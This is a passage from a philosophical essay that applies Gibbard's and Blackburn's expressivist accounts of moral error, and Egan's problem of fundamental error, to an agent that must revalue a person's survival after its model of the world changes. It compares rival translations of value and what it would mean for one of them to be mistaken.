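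This is a claim about what to do, not about the speaker or the old utility function. A person can plan for situations in which everyone, including them, accepts B. If they plan even then to choose division over a coin toss between intact survival and death, they can say that B would be mistaken even if everyone accepted it, and that the people who lost the toss would have died needlessly. A realist made these remarks in the last section, and Gibbard's theory allows an expressivist to make them sincerely too.

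### What a person is already committed to

Most people have never thought about division, so Gibbard needs a way to determine what their existing opinions imply about it. He relies on a principle that Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, states in terms of hyperstates. A hyperstate is a consistent state of mind with a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. A person is committed to a claim if they would accept it in every hyperstate they could reach without changing their mind, that is, by adding opinions where they had none and dropping none.

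Gibbard models this on logic, where a conclusion follows from some premises if it belongs to every complete and consistent set of sentences that contains them. Morton argues that the model fits people less well, because they have beliefs about their own beliefs. He has no opinion about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, for example, and he knows it. If he fills in every missing opinion and drops none of his existing ones, he might come to believe that the next prime minister will be a woman while still believing that he has no opinion on the matter. No sane person could be in that state. But if only sane hyperstates count, anyone in one will have noticed that their opinions are complete. The principle then commits ordinary people to believing that their own opinions are complete, which is absurd.

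Morton considers a repair that lets a person in a hyperstate distinguish their original beliefs from those they have added. This restores sanity but also allows some very odd hyperstates. A person could have a settled opinion about each individual case and still believe, falsely, that some case remains unsettled. More generally, they might accept every instance of a general claim and reject the claim itself. Similarly, some consistent systems of arithmetic prove of each individual number that it has a certain property, and also prove that some number lacks it.

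These oddities do little harm when the question is whether to pay for one particular operation, since only the plans for that choice matter. Morton's last criticism is harder to avoid. People make many of their plans because they are limited, and would make different ones if they were not. Consider someone who has narrowed the translations down to A and M but cannot decide between them, and who must choose one of three operations for Ana:

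| Result of the operation | Value under A | Value under M |
|---|---|---|
| Two continuers, continuity 0.5 each | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One continuer, continuity 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two continuers, continuity 0.75 and 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The third operation looks like the sensible choice for an undecided person, because it is within 0.05 of the best under either translation. But a complete plan that follows A requires the first operation, and one that follows M requires the second. Since every plan still open forbids the third, the principle commits the person to rejecting it. Gibbard could reply that being undecided is part of the situation, so a hyperplan can require the third operation for anyone who is in doubt. That seems right, but then a complete plan must also cover what to do about one's doubts, so it cannot consist of A or M alone.

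### A natural property for every planner

The Principle of Commitment has a central part in Gibbard's attempt to make peace with realism. Schroeter and Schroeter set out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Planners have to be able to apply their plans. If two situations do not differ in any discernible matter of fact, nobody can plan to treat them differently.
2. The goddess Hera has a complete hyperplan. By the first step, whether an act is the thing to do, in her view, depends entirely on facts about the act and its situation. All the acts she plans therefore share a factual property, even if the only way to state it is an infinitely long list of alternatives.
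3. Joe, a mortal, has few plans. But the same is true of every hyperplan he could reach without changing his mind.
4. Joe is therefore already committed to the claim that some natural property constitutes being the thing to do, much as being H₂O constitutes being water.

The argument does not commit Joe to any particular property, because different hyperplans pick out different ones. Someone torn between A and M is likewise committed to the view that some natural feature of an outcome makes it the one to choose, but may have no view about whether that feature involves the total continuity or the highest continuity. Gibbard holds that semantics cannot settle this, and that it is for people engaged in ethics to determine what being the thing to do consists in, just as it is for chemists to discover what water is.

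Morton's odd hyperstates are a problem for the last step. A person could settle every act one by one and still believe that some right act falls under no suitable property. Joe would then not be committed to the general claim. Gibbard might exclude such hyperstates as unreasonable, but he would need a stronger principle than the one he stated.

Schroeter and Schroeter deny that the argument secures realism, even if it works. A realist, they say, holds that everyone who understands a value word uses it to signify the same property, and that one's present judgement about what has that property could be false. To test the first claim, they imagine Andy, whose only basic plan is to maximise hand-clasping, and Greta, who cares only about counting blades of grass. Both use the word "zing" for whatever they plan to do, which on Gibbard's account is enough for it to mean "the thing to do". Suppose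 that the right thing to do is whatever promotes human flourishing. Nothing in Andy's use of "zing" connects it with flourishing, so it would be perverse to interpret him as talking about that. It is much more natural to say that his word signifies hand-clasping and hers signifies grass-counting, in which case they have no common subject to disagree about, even though their plans conflict.

Their objection to Gibbard's account of error is similar. Hera plans always to maximise her own pleasure, and plans to do the same if she is Zeus. Zeus plans to seek glory, so Hera can say that he is mistaken and that thinking an act right does not make it right. But if her word "right" signifies whatever she now plans to do, her own current opinions about what is right cannot be false.

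Gibbard asked what makes a clash of plans a real disagreement, unlike a difference in taste over ice cream. He answered that each side must be able to explain the other's error without saying "because you are you and I am me". Schroeter and Schroeter find this requirement too easy to satisfy. Hera can say that an excessive attachment to glory blinds Zeus, and Zeus can say that Hera reasons badly, even if nothing makes it the case that they are talking about the same property.

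The objection is strong against the claim that Gibbard has given realists what they want. An agent that accepts A will call M mistaken, an agent that accepts M will call A mistaken, and Gibbard has no neutral theory of meaning that an onlooker could use to decide which is right. The objection is weaker against the use of the word "mistaken". The critics propose that "zing" signifies whatever its speaker currently plans to do, but Gibbard need not accept this. He can say that the onlooker's question is about what to do, and that nobody can answer it without taking a side.

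### Plans made in an old vocabulary

A hyperplan covers every situation, but a planner has to describe those situations. Daskal gives the example of "Buy low, sell high", which is useless as a plan because nobody can tell at the time of a trade whether the price is low. Morton likewise describes a person completing their beliefs by "using concepts available to me". An agent that changes its model gains some concepts and may lose others, so a plan that was complete in the old terms can have gaps in the new ones.

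According to Schroeter and Schroeter, Gibbard thought that planners must ultimately describe situations and actions by their observable properties. A complete plan in those terms would specify what to do after every possible series of signals. De Blanc's old and new models have the same signals and actions, so an agent with such a plan could keep it through any change of model and would never need a translation. Real agents instead have plans like "keep Ana alive", and A, M and B are rival ways of working out what this requires when a surgeon reports that two people have woken up. How much of the old plan still applies depends on what the new model does to the old possibilities.

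A new model may split the old model's possibilities, so that every new possibility falls inside an old one. Suppose the old model included the possibility that Ana survives, and the new one distinguishes surviving with a whole brain from surviving with half of one. If the agent planned to pay for Ana's survival whatever else was true, it already has a plan for both cases, and a translation that treats half a brain as death is mistaken by the agent's own commitments. The agent can still adopt that translation, but only by changing its mind. If it had planned only for ordinary recoveries, it has no plan for survival with half a brain and still has to make one.

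The problem is worse if the new possibilities cut across the old ones. Suppose that in the old model a later person counted as Ana only if they had her living body, while the new model includes only psychological continuity. The new possibility "one continuer with continuity 0.9" then contains some cases that were survival under the old model and others that were death. The agent planned to pay in the first group and refuse in the second, and it can no longer tell them apart. If it can keep track of bodies as well as continuity, the new model merely splits the old possibilities. If it cannot, no complete plan in the new terms preserves all of its old plans, so it cannot reach any hyperstate without changing its mind. The Principle of Commitment then counts the agent as committed to every claim, including both that B is mistaken and that B is correct, because any claim trivially holds in all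 of zero hyperstates. The agent must decide which old plan to give up before the principle is of any use.

A new model may also rule out possibilities that the old one allowed. Suppose the old model included souls. If surgeons transplanted the halves of Ana's brain into two bodies, her soul might go to the left one, to the right one or to neither, and the agent planned to rescue whoever had it. In the new model there are two continuers, each with continuity 0.9, and no further fact about which of the three outcomes occurred. The old plan remains consistent, but it now covers only situations that cannot arise. The agent can adopt A, M or B without dropping any plan that still applies to something, so its old commitments do not count against any of them. If B is mistaken, it can only be mistaken according to some judgement the agent makes after the change.

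### Models that can grow

Yalcin revised the theory of hyperplans in a way that seems well suited to this problem. To answer the complaint that hyperplans are mysterious, he proposed building them from materials philosophers already use. On his account, an option is a set of centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a particular person and time marked. A hyperplan is then a function from sets of options to the options it permits.

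Suppose an agent can choose between "Ana survives" and "Ana dies", and its hyperplan permits only the first. The agent then comes to see the first option as two, surviving with a whole brain and surviving with half. Yalcin's function treats this as a new set of three options, and what it permitted before does not determine what it permits now. Yalcin also mentions a simpler version, in which the function ignores how the options are divided and marks a region of the total space as permitted. In that version, the old permission covers both of the new options. He suspects that this version is inadequate, because some people's plans seem sensitive to how their options are divided.

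Neither version helps when the worlds change, since a function on sets of old worlds is undefined for sets of new ones. Yalcin's rule for situations an agent has not planned for is that the agent will act on its beliefs and desires alone. This is a reasonable prediction, but if the agent wants Ana to survive, its desire will have the same problem as its plan.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed reverse Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents who become aware of new possibilities. When such an agent discovers a new possibility, it keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If it thought Ana twice as likely to survive intact as to die, it still thinks so after it learns that she might divide. It also keeps its preferences among the old outcomes. These constraints are sensible, but A, M and B all satisfy them, since they differ only over division. The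 theory does not determine how much the agent should value the new outcome. It is also little help when a new model removes possibilities, because it concerns those that an agent gains.

### How much to pay for a division

The agent therefore has to settle the value of division by making new judgements, and Gibbard's apparatus can show what follows from each one. Suppose the agent accepts Parfit's argument that a double success cannot be a failure, and so rules out B. It has not chosen between A and M. Ana will now die unless the agent pays for an operation that will divide her, leaving two continuers with continuity 0.9 each. The agent pays in some other good that it values equally under all three translations, and one unit of this good is worth as much as one person's intact survival. The table gives the net value of paying and what each translation requires:

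| Price | A | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | pay (1.3) | pay (0.4) | refuse (−0.5) |
| 0.9 | pay (0.9) | either (0) | refuse (−0.9) |
| 1 | pay (0.8) | refuse (−0.1) | refuse (−1) |
| 2 | refuse (−0.2) | refuse (−1.1) | refuse (−2) |

At a price of 0.5, both of the remaining plans require the agent to pay, so it is committed to paying. If it refuses, or adopts a translation on which it should refuse, it is mistaken by its own standards. At a price of 2, it is committed to refusing. At a price of 1, it has no commitment, since A requires it to pay and M requires it not to. At exactly 0.9, it is committed to the view that paying is permissible, but not to the view that refusing is wrong.

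A realist would say that this agent does not yet know exactly what division is worth. Gibbard's agent is undecided, but it can talk in much the same way. If every plan it has left open follows either A or M and forbids whatever goes against that translation, then according to each plan exactly one of the two is mistaken. The agent is therefore committed to saying that one of them is mistaken, and can add that it has yet to work out which.

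But a hyperplan can permit several options, so one complete plan would permit both paying and refusing at every price between 0.9 and 1.8. On that plan neither A nor M is mistaken in this choice, and an agent that adopted it would have decided that either option is acceptable. This is a mild version of Wei Dai's suspicion that no translation is the principled one. An undecided agent still has to settle the question, and until it has ruled out the permissive plan, it is not entitled to say that one of A and M must be wrong. It can still say that B is wrong, because the permissive plan also requires it to pay 0.5.

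### Norms about norms

An agent may be able to close the gap between 0.9 and 1.8 without thinking further about division itself, if it accepts a norm for choosing translations. Suppose it accepts that no outcome first described in the new model should count as better than the best outcome of the old one. This cautious norm rules out A and leaves M, so the agent is committed to refusing at a price of 1, and A is mistaken by the agent's own commitments. Suppose instead it accepts that the value one continuer adds to an outcome should not depend on whether there is another. The second continuer adds 0.9 under A and nothing under M, so this norm rules out M and commits the agent to paying. Both norms are reasonable and either would close the gap, but they commit the agent to opposite choices.

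Gibbard used higher-order norms to explain the difference between a personal ideal and a demand of reason. As Sinnott-Armstrong describes it, someone who refuses alcohol as a personal commitment also accepts higher-order norms that permit other people to live differently, while someone who considers drinking irrational accepts higher-order norms that require everyone to reject it. An agent could likewise hold M as a personal commitment or as a requirement on every agent. It will refuse to follow A in both cases, but it will call an agent that follows A mistaken only in the second.

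Sinnott-Armstrong objects that the explanation never ends. He might accept a norm against volunteering for war, and a second norm that requires everyone to accept the first, but regard the second as optional. A third norm could make the second compulsory, but he could then ask whether the third is optional. The realist needs no such series, since a fact about value would rule out every contrary norm at every level. The objection has more force against the claim that M is binding on everybody than against an agent that only wants to choose a translation, because the agent can stop at the first level where it has no real doubt.

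With higher-order norms, a translation can also be mistaken without anyone being at fault. Daskal discusses Gibbard's example of Greeks who believe that people should develop human excellence, and that for the Scythians this means being warlike. The Greeks also believe that each community should accept whatever norms survive its own most thorough discussion, and for the Scythians those norms favour pleasure and therefore peace. The Greeks conclude that the Scythians ought to fight but also ought to accept norms that prescribe peace. In the Greeks' view, Scythians who live peacefully have planned as they should and done the wrong thing. Similarly, a follower of A could say that another agent revised its values impeccably, arrived at M, and was still mistaken.

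Daskal thinks this combination is unstable, because any good reason to defer to the Scythians' considered judgement about what they should plan is equally a reason to defer to them about what they should do. The follower of A would then have to either say that the other agent was right to refuse at a price of 1 or find fault with how it arrived at M. If the two agents also disagree about how to revise values, appealing to their plans about how to plan will not help them, because, as Schroeter and Schroeter point out, such plans can diverge just as radically as plans about what to do.

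## Blackburn's account of moral error

An agent that accepts A can call another agent's preference for M mistaken simply by disagreeing with it. It is harder to see what the agent is doing when it wonders whether A itself is a mistake. Simon Blackburn, whose expressivism starts from attitudes such as approval and disapproval, called expressions of moral fallibility "the hardest context of all" for an expressivist to understand (quoted in Gamester 2021, *Fallibility without Facts*).

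Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, illustrates the difficulty with an example. If the cat isn't on the mat, someone who believes it is there is mistaken, while someone who wants it to be there has an unsatisfied desire but need not have made a mistake. Expressivists think that a moral judgement is more like the desire, so they have to explain how it could be mistaken.

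### Earning the right to talk of truth

Blackburn called his project quasi-realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism*, a quasi-realist starts from an anti-realist view of the world and tries to earn the right to talk as realists do. Blackburn told Dall'Agnol (2002), in *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, that he sympathised with the emotivists, early expressivists who held that people voice attitudes when they moralise. The error theorist J. L. Mackie had agreed with them that there are no moral facts, and concluded that ordinary moral language is full of mistakes. Blackburn thought ordinary moral language was sound and philosophers were wrong to demand something like Plato's Forms to support it.

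Blackburn had a slow way and a fast way of earning the right to realist talk. The slow way is to take realist-sounding constructions one at a time and explain what attitude each expresses. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), for example, he discussed the claim that if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong too. A person can say this without disapproving of lying. They are endorsing a way of combining attitudes, in which anyone who disapproves of lying also disapproves of getting a little brother to lie. If they then disapprove of lying but not of getting their brother to lie, they have a combination of attitudes that they themselves reject. He thought this explained why the argument from this claim and "lying is wrong" to "getting your little brother to lie is wrong" is valid.

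The fast way starts with deflationism about truth. Once moral sentences can be true or false, putting them after "if" poses no special difficulty. Blackburn thought that results from the slow way made the fast way more secure.

Blackburn did not want to earn the right to everything a realist might say. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*, reports that Blackburn accepted sentences like "Whether something is wrong is independent of us and our attitudes", which he considered part of ordinary moral practice, but did not want to defend mistaken philosophical theories about that practice. Schwarz doubts that this distinction can be maintained. If wrongness is independent of attitudes, people can recognise it, and whoever recognises it is bound to oppose it, then there seem to be properties that people can detect and that inevitably produce opposition when they do. David Lewis called this theory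 "moral realism". Wherever the distinction is drawn, Blackburn can accept "B would be mistaken even if everyone accepted it", because people say this when they argue about what to do.

None of this yet explains how a person can doubt their own view. Gamester points out that deflationism lets someone who thinks eating meat is wrong add that this is a fact, but does not help them make sense of the possibility that it isn't.

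### Truth at the limit of improvement

In 1984 Blackburn had not yet accepted deflationism, and he tried to construct a notion of moral truth that left room for error. People can improve their attitudes, for instance by learning more about the things they disapprove of. Blackburn imagined the set of attitudes that would result from taking every possible opportunity for improvement, and proposed that a moral commitment is true if it belongs to that set. Since nobody has taken every opportunity, anyone's present attitudes may differ from the best set. An agent would be mistaken to accept a commitment that these improvements would remove, and a whole society could be mistaken in the same way.

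But there may be no best set. Bex-Priestley pictures a great hall of hypothetical observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. Suppose you most admire Irene. She may think she could be better and admire Jon, who admires Karen. The series might end with Edna, who sees nothing in herself to improve, but it might also go on forever or lead back to Irene. There can still be a verdict in an endless series if everyone after a certain point agrees. It is worse if Irene admires both Jon and Jerry, and following Jon leads to different verdicts from following Jerry.

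Blackburn had considered such forks, using an example from David Hume. A young reader may prefer Ovid and an older one Tacitus, without either preference being a defect. He answered that a person who recognises such a fork has learned something, and should stop claiming that either preference is the true one. An agent that found that one faultless path led to A and another to M would therefore improve its outlook by no longer calling either of them correct. Its outlook would then be close to Gibbard's permissive plan, which allows both paying and refusing at any price between 0.9 and 1.8.

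The proposal may also tie truth too closely to improvement. In a review of *Spreading the Word*, Wright (1985) discusses Blackburn's conditional that if a person forms beliefs only in the proper way and ends up believing p, then p is true. Blackburn thought such conditionals should be acceptable but not trivial, because even the best methods of inquiry are fallible. He complained that coherence theories of truth make these conditionals trivial. His own proposal risks the same complaint, because if "the proper way" means making every possible improvement, the conditional is true by definition. The conditional is substantial only for people who use good methods but have not yet made every improvement those methods allow.

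Wright suspected that this was a clue to how values differ from plain matters of fact, and argued that Blackburn needed some such difference. If quasi-realists can copy every feature of factual talk, they cannot state what they want to deny. Blackburn later told Dall'Agnol that expressivists do need a robust concept of representation, though perhaps not of truth. He thought that saying there is a table in the room answers to the world in a way that making a promise or a moral judgement does not.

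Blackburn also backed away from defining moral truth. In a 2009 reply to the philosopher Andy Egan, he said he was "not very forthcoming" about what moral error itself is. According to Bex-Priestley, he added that "instability" would be an implausible answer for anyone without pragmatist leanings.

### The fear of being mistaken

Blackburn retained an account of doubt. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he listed information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence among the things he admired. He knew that other people lacked them to some degree and formed bad opinions as a result, and he thought it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. He could therefore think that some of his own opinions might come from the same defects. On this proposal, a person who fears they are mistaken about eating meat fears that their view came from such a defect and would not survive its removal.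 Gamester calls this the Instability Proposal and finds an early form of it in Blackburn's work from 1971.

The fear combines a belief about what one would think in other circumstances with admiration for those circumstances. Both are needed. Most people would abandon some of their moral views if they were drunk or exhausted, but this doesn't worry them, because they don't regard those states as improvements. Neither the belief nor the admiration requires a fact about value that the moral view has to match.

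Blackburn explained confidence in a similar way. He told Dall'Agnol that he knew people shouldn't be unkind to children, because he couldn't imagine anything that would change his mind. He believed quite firmly that there should be a minimum wage, but he didn't claim to know it, because he wasn't an economist and someone might persuade him that it did harm. In his view, people who claim to know something are partly signalling that they consider the question closed. An agent might say that it knows B is wrong but only believes that A is better than M.

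### Repairing a ship at sea

The traits Blackburn admired are open to criticism too. What a person calls maturity may be tiredness, and a love of coherence may lead them to ignore awkward cases. Blackburn wrote that when he investigates his own opinions, he stands on one part of "the (Neurath) boat" and inspects the other parts. The philosopher Otto Neurath had compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it. Similarly, a person can use imagination to test a principle they value for its coherence, and later use coherence to test what their imagination suggested.

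Gamester contrasts the ship picture, in which no norm is highest, with a hierarchy of higher-order norms. The hierarchy either goes on for ever or stops at a highest norm that no other norm governs. If it stops, it is unclear how anyone could think the highest norm mistaken. The ship picture gives expressivists a better answer to Sinnott-Armstrong, who objected that Gibbard's higher-order norms never end. A person who doubts one norm can check it against others they don't currently doubt, without needing an endless series of higher norms.

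The picture does not guarantee that the repairs will be good. The sailors might replace every plank, always standing on timber they consider sound, and end up with a ship they would have refused to board at the start.

### What error is, and what worriers are doing

Blackburn distinguished the question of what moral error is from that of what someone is doing when they worry about it. He gave only a deflationary answer to the first, that the judgement that p is mistaken if and only if not-p. The judgement that stealing is wrong is mistaken if stealing is not wrong, just as the judgement that grass is green is mistaken if grass is not green. Bex-Priestley asks what more anyone could say. In the case of a person who divides, the judgement that division is better than intact survival is mistaken if division is not better. Anyone who wants to know more has to think about division itself and what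 a second continuer adds.

Blackburn uses instability to explain what it is to worry about being mistaken. If he also used it to define error, "A is mistaken" would mean something like "I would give up A if I improved", which is a prediction about the speaker. On his view, an agent that calls A mistaken is rejecting A, and it can do this without any opinion about its own future.

Gamester finds the deflationary answer unsatisfying. People were puzzled about how an attitude could be correct or incorrect, and Blackburn sends them back to ethics, where any answer will be another attitude. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, complains that Blackburn never quite specified the state of mind that "I might be mistaken" expresses. This complaint is more damaging than Gamester's, because Blackburn set out to explain that state of mind. He named some traits he admired, but did not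 say whose standards, held at what time, determine what counts as an improvement.

### The comparison with chance

Blackburn defended his silence about what error is by comparing value judgements with judgements about the probability of a single event. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Tomorrow's weather won't show whether that figure was right. It is notoriously hard to say what fact about tomorrow would make 70 per cent correct and 60 per cent incorrect. Blackburn followed the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who thought that people who state a probability express a degree of confidence.

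Estimates can still be better or worse. A forecaster who has studied the pressure charts has a better one than someone who guesses. The forecaster can also worry that 70 per cent is wrong, perhaps because they paid too much attention to last week's storm. They don't need a theory of what makes probabilities true to have this worry or act on it. Blackburn told Dall'Agnol that opinions about chances can become more and more solidly based until people give up on improving them and start to talk of knowledge, as they do about the half-life of a radioactive atom.

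An agent that wonders whether division is worth 0.9 or 1.8 could be in the forecaster's position. It can doubt its estimate and try to improve it without being able to say what would make either figure true. But a forecaster can also check forecasts against a record, which the agent doesn't have. If it rained on only 400 of the 1,000 days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, something is wrong with the forecasts. A thousand divisions would teach the agent a great deal about how continuers live, but it would still have to judge how much a second continuer was worth. The comparison explains how the agent can doubt its estimate without a truth condition, but gives it less help in finding out whether the doubt is justified.

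### Suspecting that A was the wrong choice

Blackburn's account of doubt applies easily to ontology change, though he did not discuss it. Suppose an agent has chosen A over M as its translation of the value of Ana's survival. On his account, to suspect that this was a mistake is to suspect that the choice came from a defect the agent would like to be rid of.

The agent may have lacked imagination, for example. It was thinking of two continuers with continuity 0.9 each, and may never have pictured five with continuity 0.25, each of whom remembers a little of Ana's life and shares few of her plans. A gives this outcome a value of 1.25 and so ranks it above Ana's intact survival, while M gives it 0.25. If the agent would drop A after picturing the five, then A appealed to it because it had considered only a narrow range of cases.

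M has awkward cases too. Suppose Ana divides into two continuers with continuity 0.9 each, and one of them falls seriously ill. Under M, that one's recovery has no value, because the other keeps the highest continuity at 0.9 either way. An agent that switched to M because of the five faint continuers might return to A after spending an hour with the sick one.

The agent might instead have been ill informed about how continuers get on with each other, or insensitive to what having two mothers would be like for Ana's daughter. It might be incoherent, if it adds up the continuity of Ana's continuers but would see no gain in its own division. The agent can investigate each of these suspicions, and none of them is about whether A matches V, the realist's ranking of outcomes by their actual value.

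### Approving a change before and after

An agent can approve of a change in its values beforehand, or only once the change has happened. In his reply to Egan, Blackburn illustrates the difference with a gallery visitor who replaces one taste after another, approving of each step, until none of the original tastes is left. The visitor may be glad of the result but would not have chosen it on arrival. Blackburn also describes a convert who approves of each step of a decline and experiences it as the visitor experiences their education.

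Ridge distinguishes three ways of asking whether a belief would survive a series of improvements. The changes may count as improvements by the believer's standards now, by the standards they have at each stage, or by those they have at the end. An invented example shows that the answers can differ. Suppose an agent values two continuers at h + k·l, where h is the higher continuity, l is the lower, and k is the weight it gives to the second continuer. M is the case where k is 0, and A is the case where k is 1. The agent starts with M and raises k by 0.1 at a time:

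| Weight k | Value of division (continuity 0.9 each) | Compared with intact survival (1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (M) | 0.90 | worse |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | worse |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | better |
| 1 (A) | 1.80 | better |

The agent first judges that division is worse than intact survival. It thinks a second continuer should count for a little, so it approves of raising k to 0.1, but it would reject any weight that made division better than intact survival. Once it has lived with 0.1 for a while, 0.2 seems reasonable, and it continues in this way until it reaches A and approves of all ten steps in retrospect. Its original judgement survives every change it approved of at the start, but not the changes it approved of at each stage or those it approves of at the end.

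Ridge prefers the test that uses the standards of each stage, because if a belief passes that test, its holder has no rational way to abandon it. But an agent that reaches A by such steps has not learned that A is right. Ten equally agreeable steps might lead from A to M, and after taking them the agent would be just as satisfied with M.

The agent's satisfaction is weak evidence because the change that produced A also produced the standards the agent now uses to approve of it. Imagine two agents that both moved from M to A. One spent years talking to people who had divided and to their families. The other heard only from a clinic that sells the operation. Both are now content with A and approve of every step they took. If the first agent has more reason to trust its view, it is because of how it reached that view, and anyone who says this is relying on their own admiration for information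 and sensitivity. Blackburn would accept this, since everyone has to rely on some of their values when judging others.

Disapproving of a change beforehand does not settle whether it is a mistake either. The gallery visitor might have dismissed the later tastes out of inexperience, and the agent that started with M might have rejected A because it had never met anyone who had divided. An agent that wants to check A therefore has to examine each step towards it and ask whether that step came from learning something or from habit or flattery. The convert can do this too, as long as the decline has left some of their old standards in place. If the decline has corrupted every standard that could expose it, nothing the convert would count as an improvement will reveal the error. Egan objected that Blackburn's account leaves people unable to suspect this of themselves.

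## Whether an expressivist can admit an error that no improvement would reveal

### Egan's three claims

Egan acknowledged in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that Blackburn's account of doubt explains most of the ways people worry about being wrong, but he thought it failed for one kind of mistake. He called a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead them to give it up. A fundamental error is a belief that is both stable and mistaken, so someone who holds one could keep improving by their own standards forever without discovering the mistake.

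Suppose Nadia accepts Blackburn's account. Egan argued that three claims, which Bex-Priestley sets out in Egan's own words, cannot all be true of her:

1. No Smugness: there is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that Nadia can know a priori, before looking at any evidence, that she is free of.
2. Fundamental Fallibility: people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
3. First-Person Immunity: Nadia can know a priori that she is not fundamentally mistaken.

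If Nadia accepts both Fundamental Fallibility and First-Person Immunity, she must think that other people can make a kind of error that she can't, which contradicts No Smugness.

A quasi-realist would like to keep No Smugness, since Blackburn said that it would be smug to exempt himself from error. Fundamental Fallibility is attractive because of cases like Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who is perfectly coherent and aims only to make other people suffer. No change that Caligula would welcome could lead him to give up this aim, yet most people would still say that he is wrong.

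Egan argued that Blackburn's account commits Nadia to First-Person Immunity. As Egan read the account, a belief of hers is mistaken only if some improving change would lead her to abandon it. No such change would lead her to abandon a stable belief, so none of her stable beliefs can be mistaken. The argument does not rule out error in Caligula's belief, because that belief is stable by his standards and Nadia judges it by hers.

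### A mistake the new model cannot describe

Egan wrote about moral beliefs in general. A change of ontology makes his case easier to imagine, because an agent can lose the terms it could have used to state its mistake.

Suppose an agent used to distinguish living bodies, but its model now includes only psychological continuity. It has adopted M, which counts only the highest continuity, so it gives a value of 0.9 to any outcome with one continuer of continuity 0.9. That continuer might be Ana after an illness, or a stranger to whom surgeons have copied most of Ana's memories and character. Suppose also that it matters whether the later person has Ana's body, so that M is wrong about the stranger. The agent admires information, but it regards its old interest in bodies as a confusion it has outgrown. It would therefore count a return to the old distinction as a loss, and every change it would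 welcome leaves M in place.

Someone who still distinguishes bodies can say that this agent has made a stable mistake. A realist agent could also suspect itself of such a mistake, because it could think that V, the ranking of outcomes by their actual value, may depend on something its model leaves out, and that it may never notice the omission. An expressivist agent needs another way to have this suspicion.

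### Real improvements and recognised ones

In *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009), his reply to Egan, Blackburn accepted that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it. He rejected the claim that a belief is true if nothing its holder could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. Egan had defined stability in terms of the changes a believer would endorse, and then argued as if there were no other improvements. On Blackburn's view, a belief can survive every change its holder would endorse and still be one that a real improvement would remove. For the agent that has forgotten about bodies, learning to distinguish them again might be such an improvement.

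Ridge agrees that Egan made this slip and that it undermines Egan's argument as stated, but the problem returns in another form. Sebastian Köhler, in *What Is the Problem with Fundamental Moral Error?* (2015), asked what state of mind a person expresses by saying "I might be stably mistaken". Blackburn had explained the fear of error as approval of certain changes, together with the belief that one's view might not survive them. An agent that thinks M is stable believes that M will survive every change it approves of. To also fear that M is mistaken, it would have to approve of some change that M might not survive, so Köhler concluded that the agent's thought is inconsistent. The difficulty does not arise when one person thinks another is stably mistaken, because the first can approve of a change that the second would refuse.

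An expressivist might object that Köhler assumes what he needs to prove, namely that nobody can separate real improvements from recognised ones in their own case. Ridge thinks this objection is misplaced because quasi-realists set out to earn the right to talk as realists do, so they have to say what the agent is thinking.

Blackburn wrote that if a belief is false, "an improvement is clearly on the cards, namely, replacing it with the truth". This guarantees that a belief which survives all real improvements is true, but Beddor objects in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that it makes the account circular. The account was meant to explain the fear that M is mistaken as the fear that M would not survive improvement. If getting rid of false beliefs counts as an improvement, the account uses the idea of a false belief to explain the fear of having one.

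Blackburn's distinction therefore lets an agent say "my stable translation may be mistaken" without obvious contradiction, but it does not explain what the agent would mean.

### Whose standards judge a sequence of changes

Egan sometimes spoke of a single improving change and sometimes of a series of them. Ridge distinguishes three readings of stability, on which we judge a series by the believer's standards now (from-now), at each change (each-stage) or at the end (endgame).

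These readings apply directly to an agent that changes its ontology more than once. Suppose it has adopted M in a model that describes continuers. Its next model treats a person's memories, character and habits as separate strands, and the one after that describes only streams of experience, with no continuers to count. By then it has given up M and adds up the value of the streams. The table gives four ways in which this could have happened, and whether each set of standards approves of the whole course:

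| How the agent came to give up M | Standards of the first agent | Standards at each change | Standards of the last agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned things it had always wanted to know | approve | approve | approve |
| It drifted, by steps that each seemed reasonable at the time | reject | approve | approve |
| A clinic replaced its model and its standards together | reject | reject | approve |
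| It carried out a plan that it now regrets | approve | approve | reject |

If drift is the only thing that could remove M, M is stable on the from-now reading and unstable on the other two. If the clinic is the only thing that could remove it, M is unstable only on the endgame reading. A designer could call the clinic's customer "improved" only on the endgame reading, which counts against that reading.

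Changes of ontology also cause a difficulty that ordinary changes of taste do not. The first agent's standards concern continuers, and the final model has none, so those standards may not settle whether the last change is an improvement. The last agent may also be unable to say what M was. On the each-stage reading, an agent only has to compare its current model with the next one, which it must do anyway to translate. This is a reason, besides Ridge's own, to prefer the each-stage reading, although an agent that compares only neighbouring models will not notice how far it has drifted.

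On the from-now reading, an expressivist can easily say that a stable translation may be mistaken. The agent thinks that M would survive everything the agent now regards as an improvement, but that the agent may acquire better standards along the way and then drop M. The endgame reading allows the same thought, since the agent might abandon M through steps it approved of when it took them and later regretted. Each-stage stability alone rules out every way of abandoning M through steps the agent approves of when it takes them, so Egan's problem is serious only on that reading.

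### "Would" and "could"

Ridge then offered the account he found missing in Blackburn. He explained "M might be mistaken" roughly as the thought that some standard of evidence the agent accepts would permit the agent not to be confident of M, given some body of evidence.

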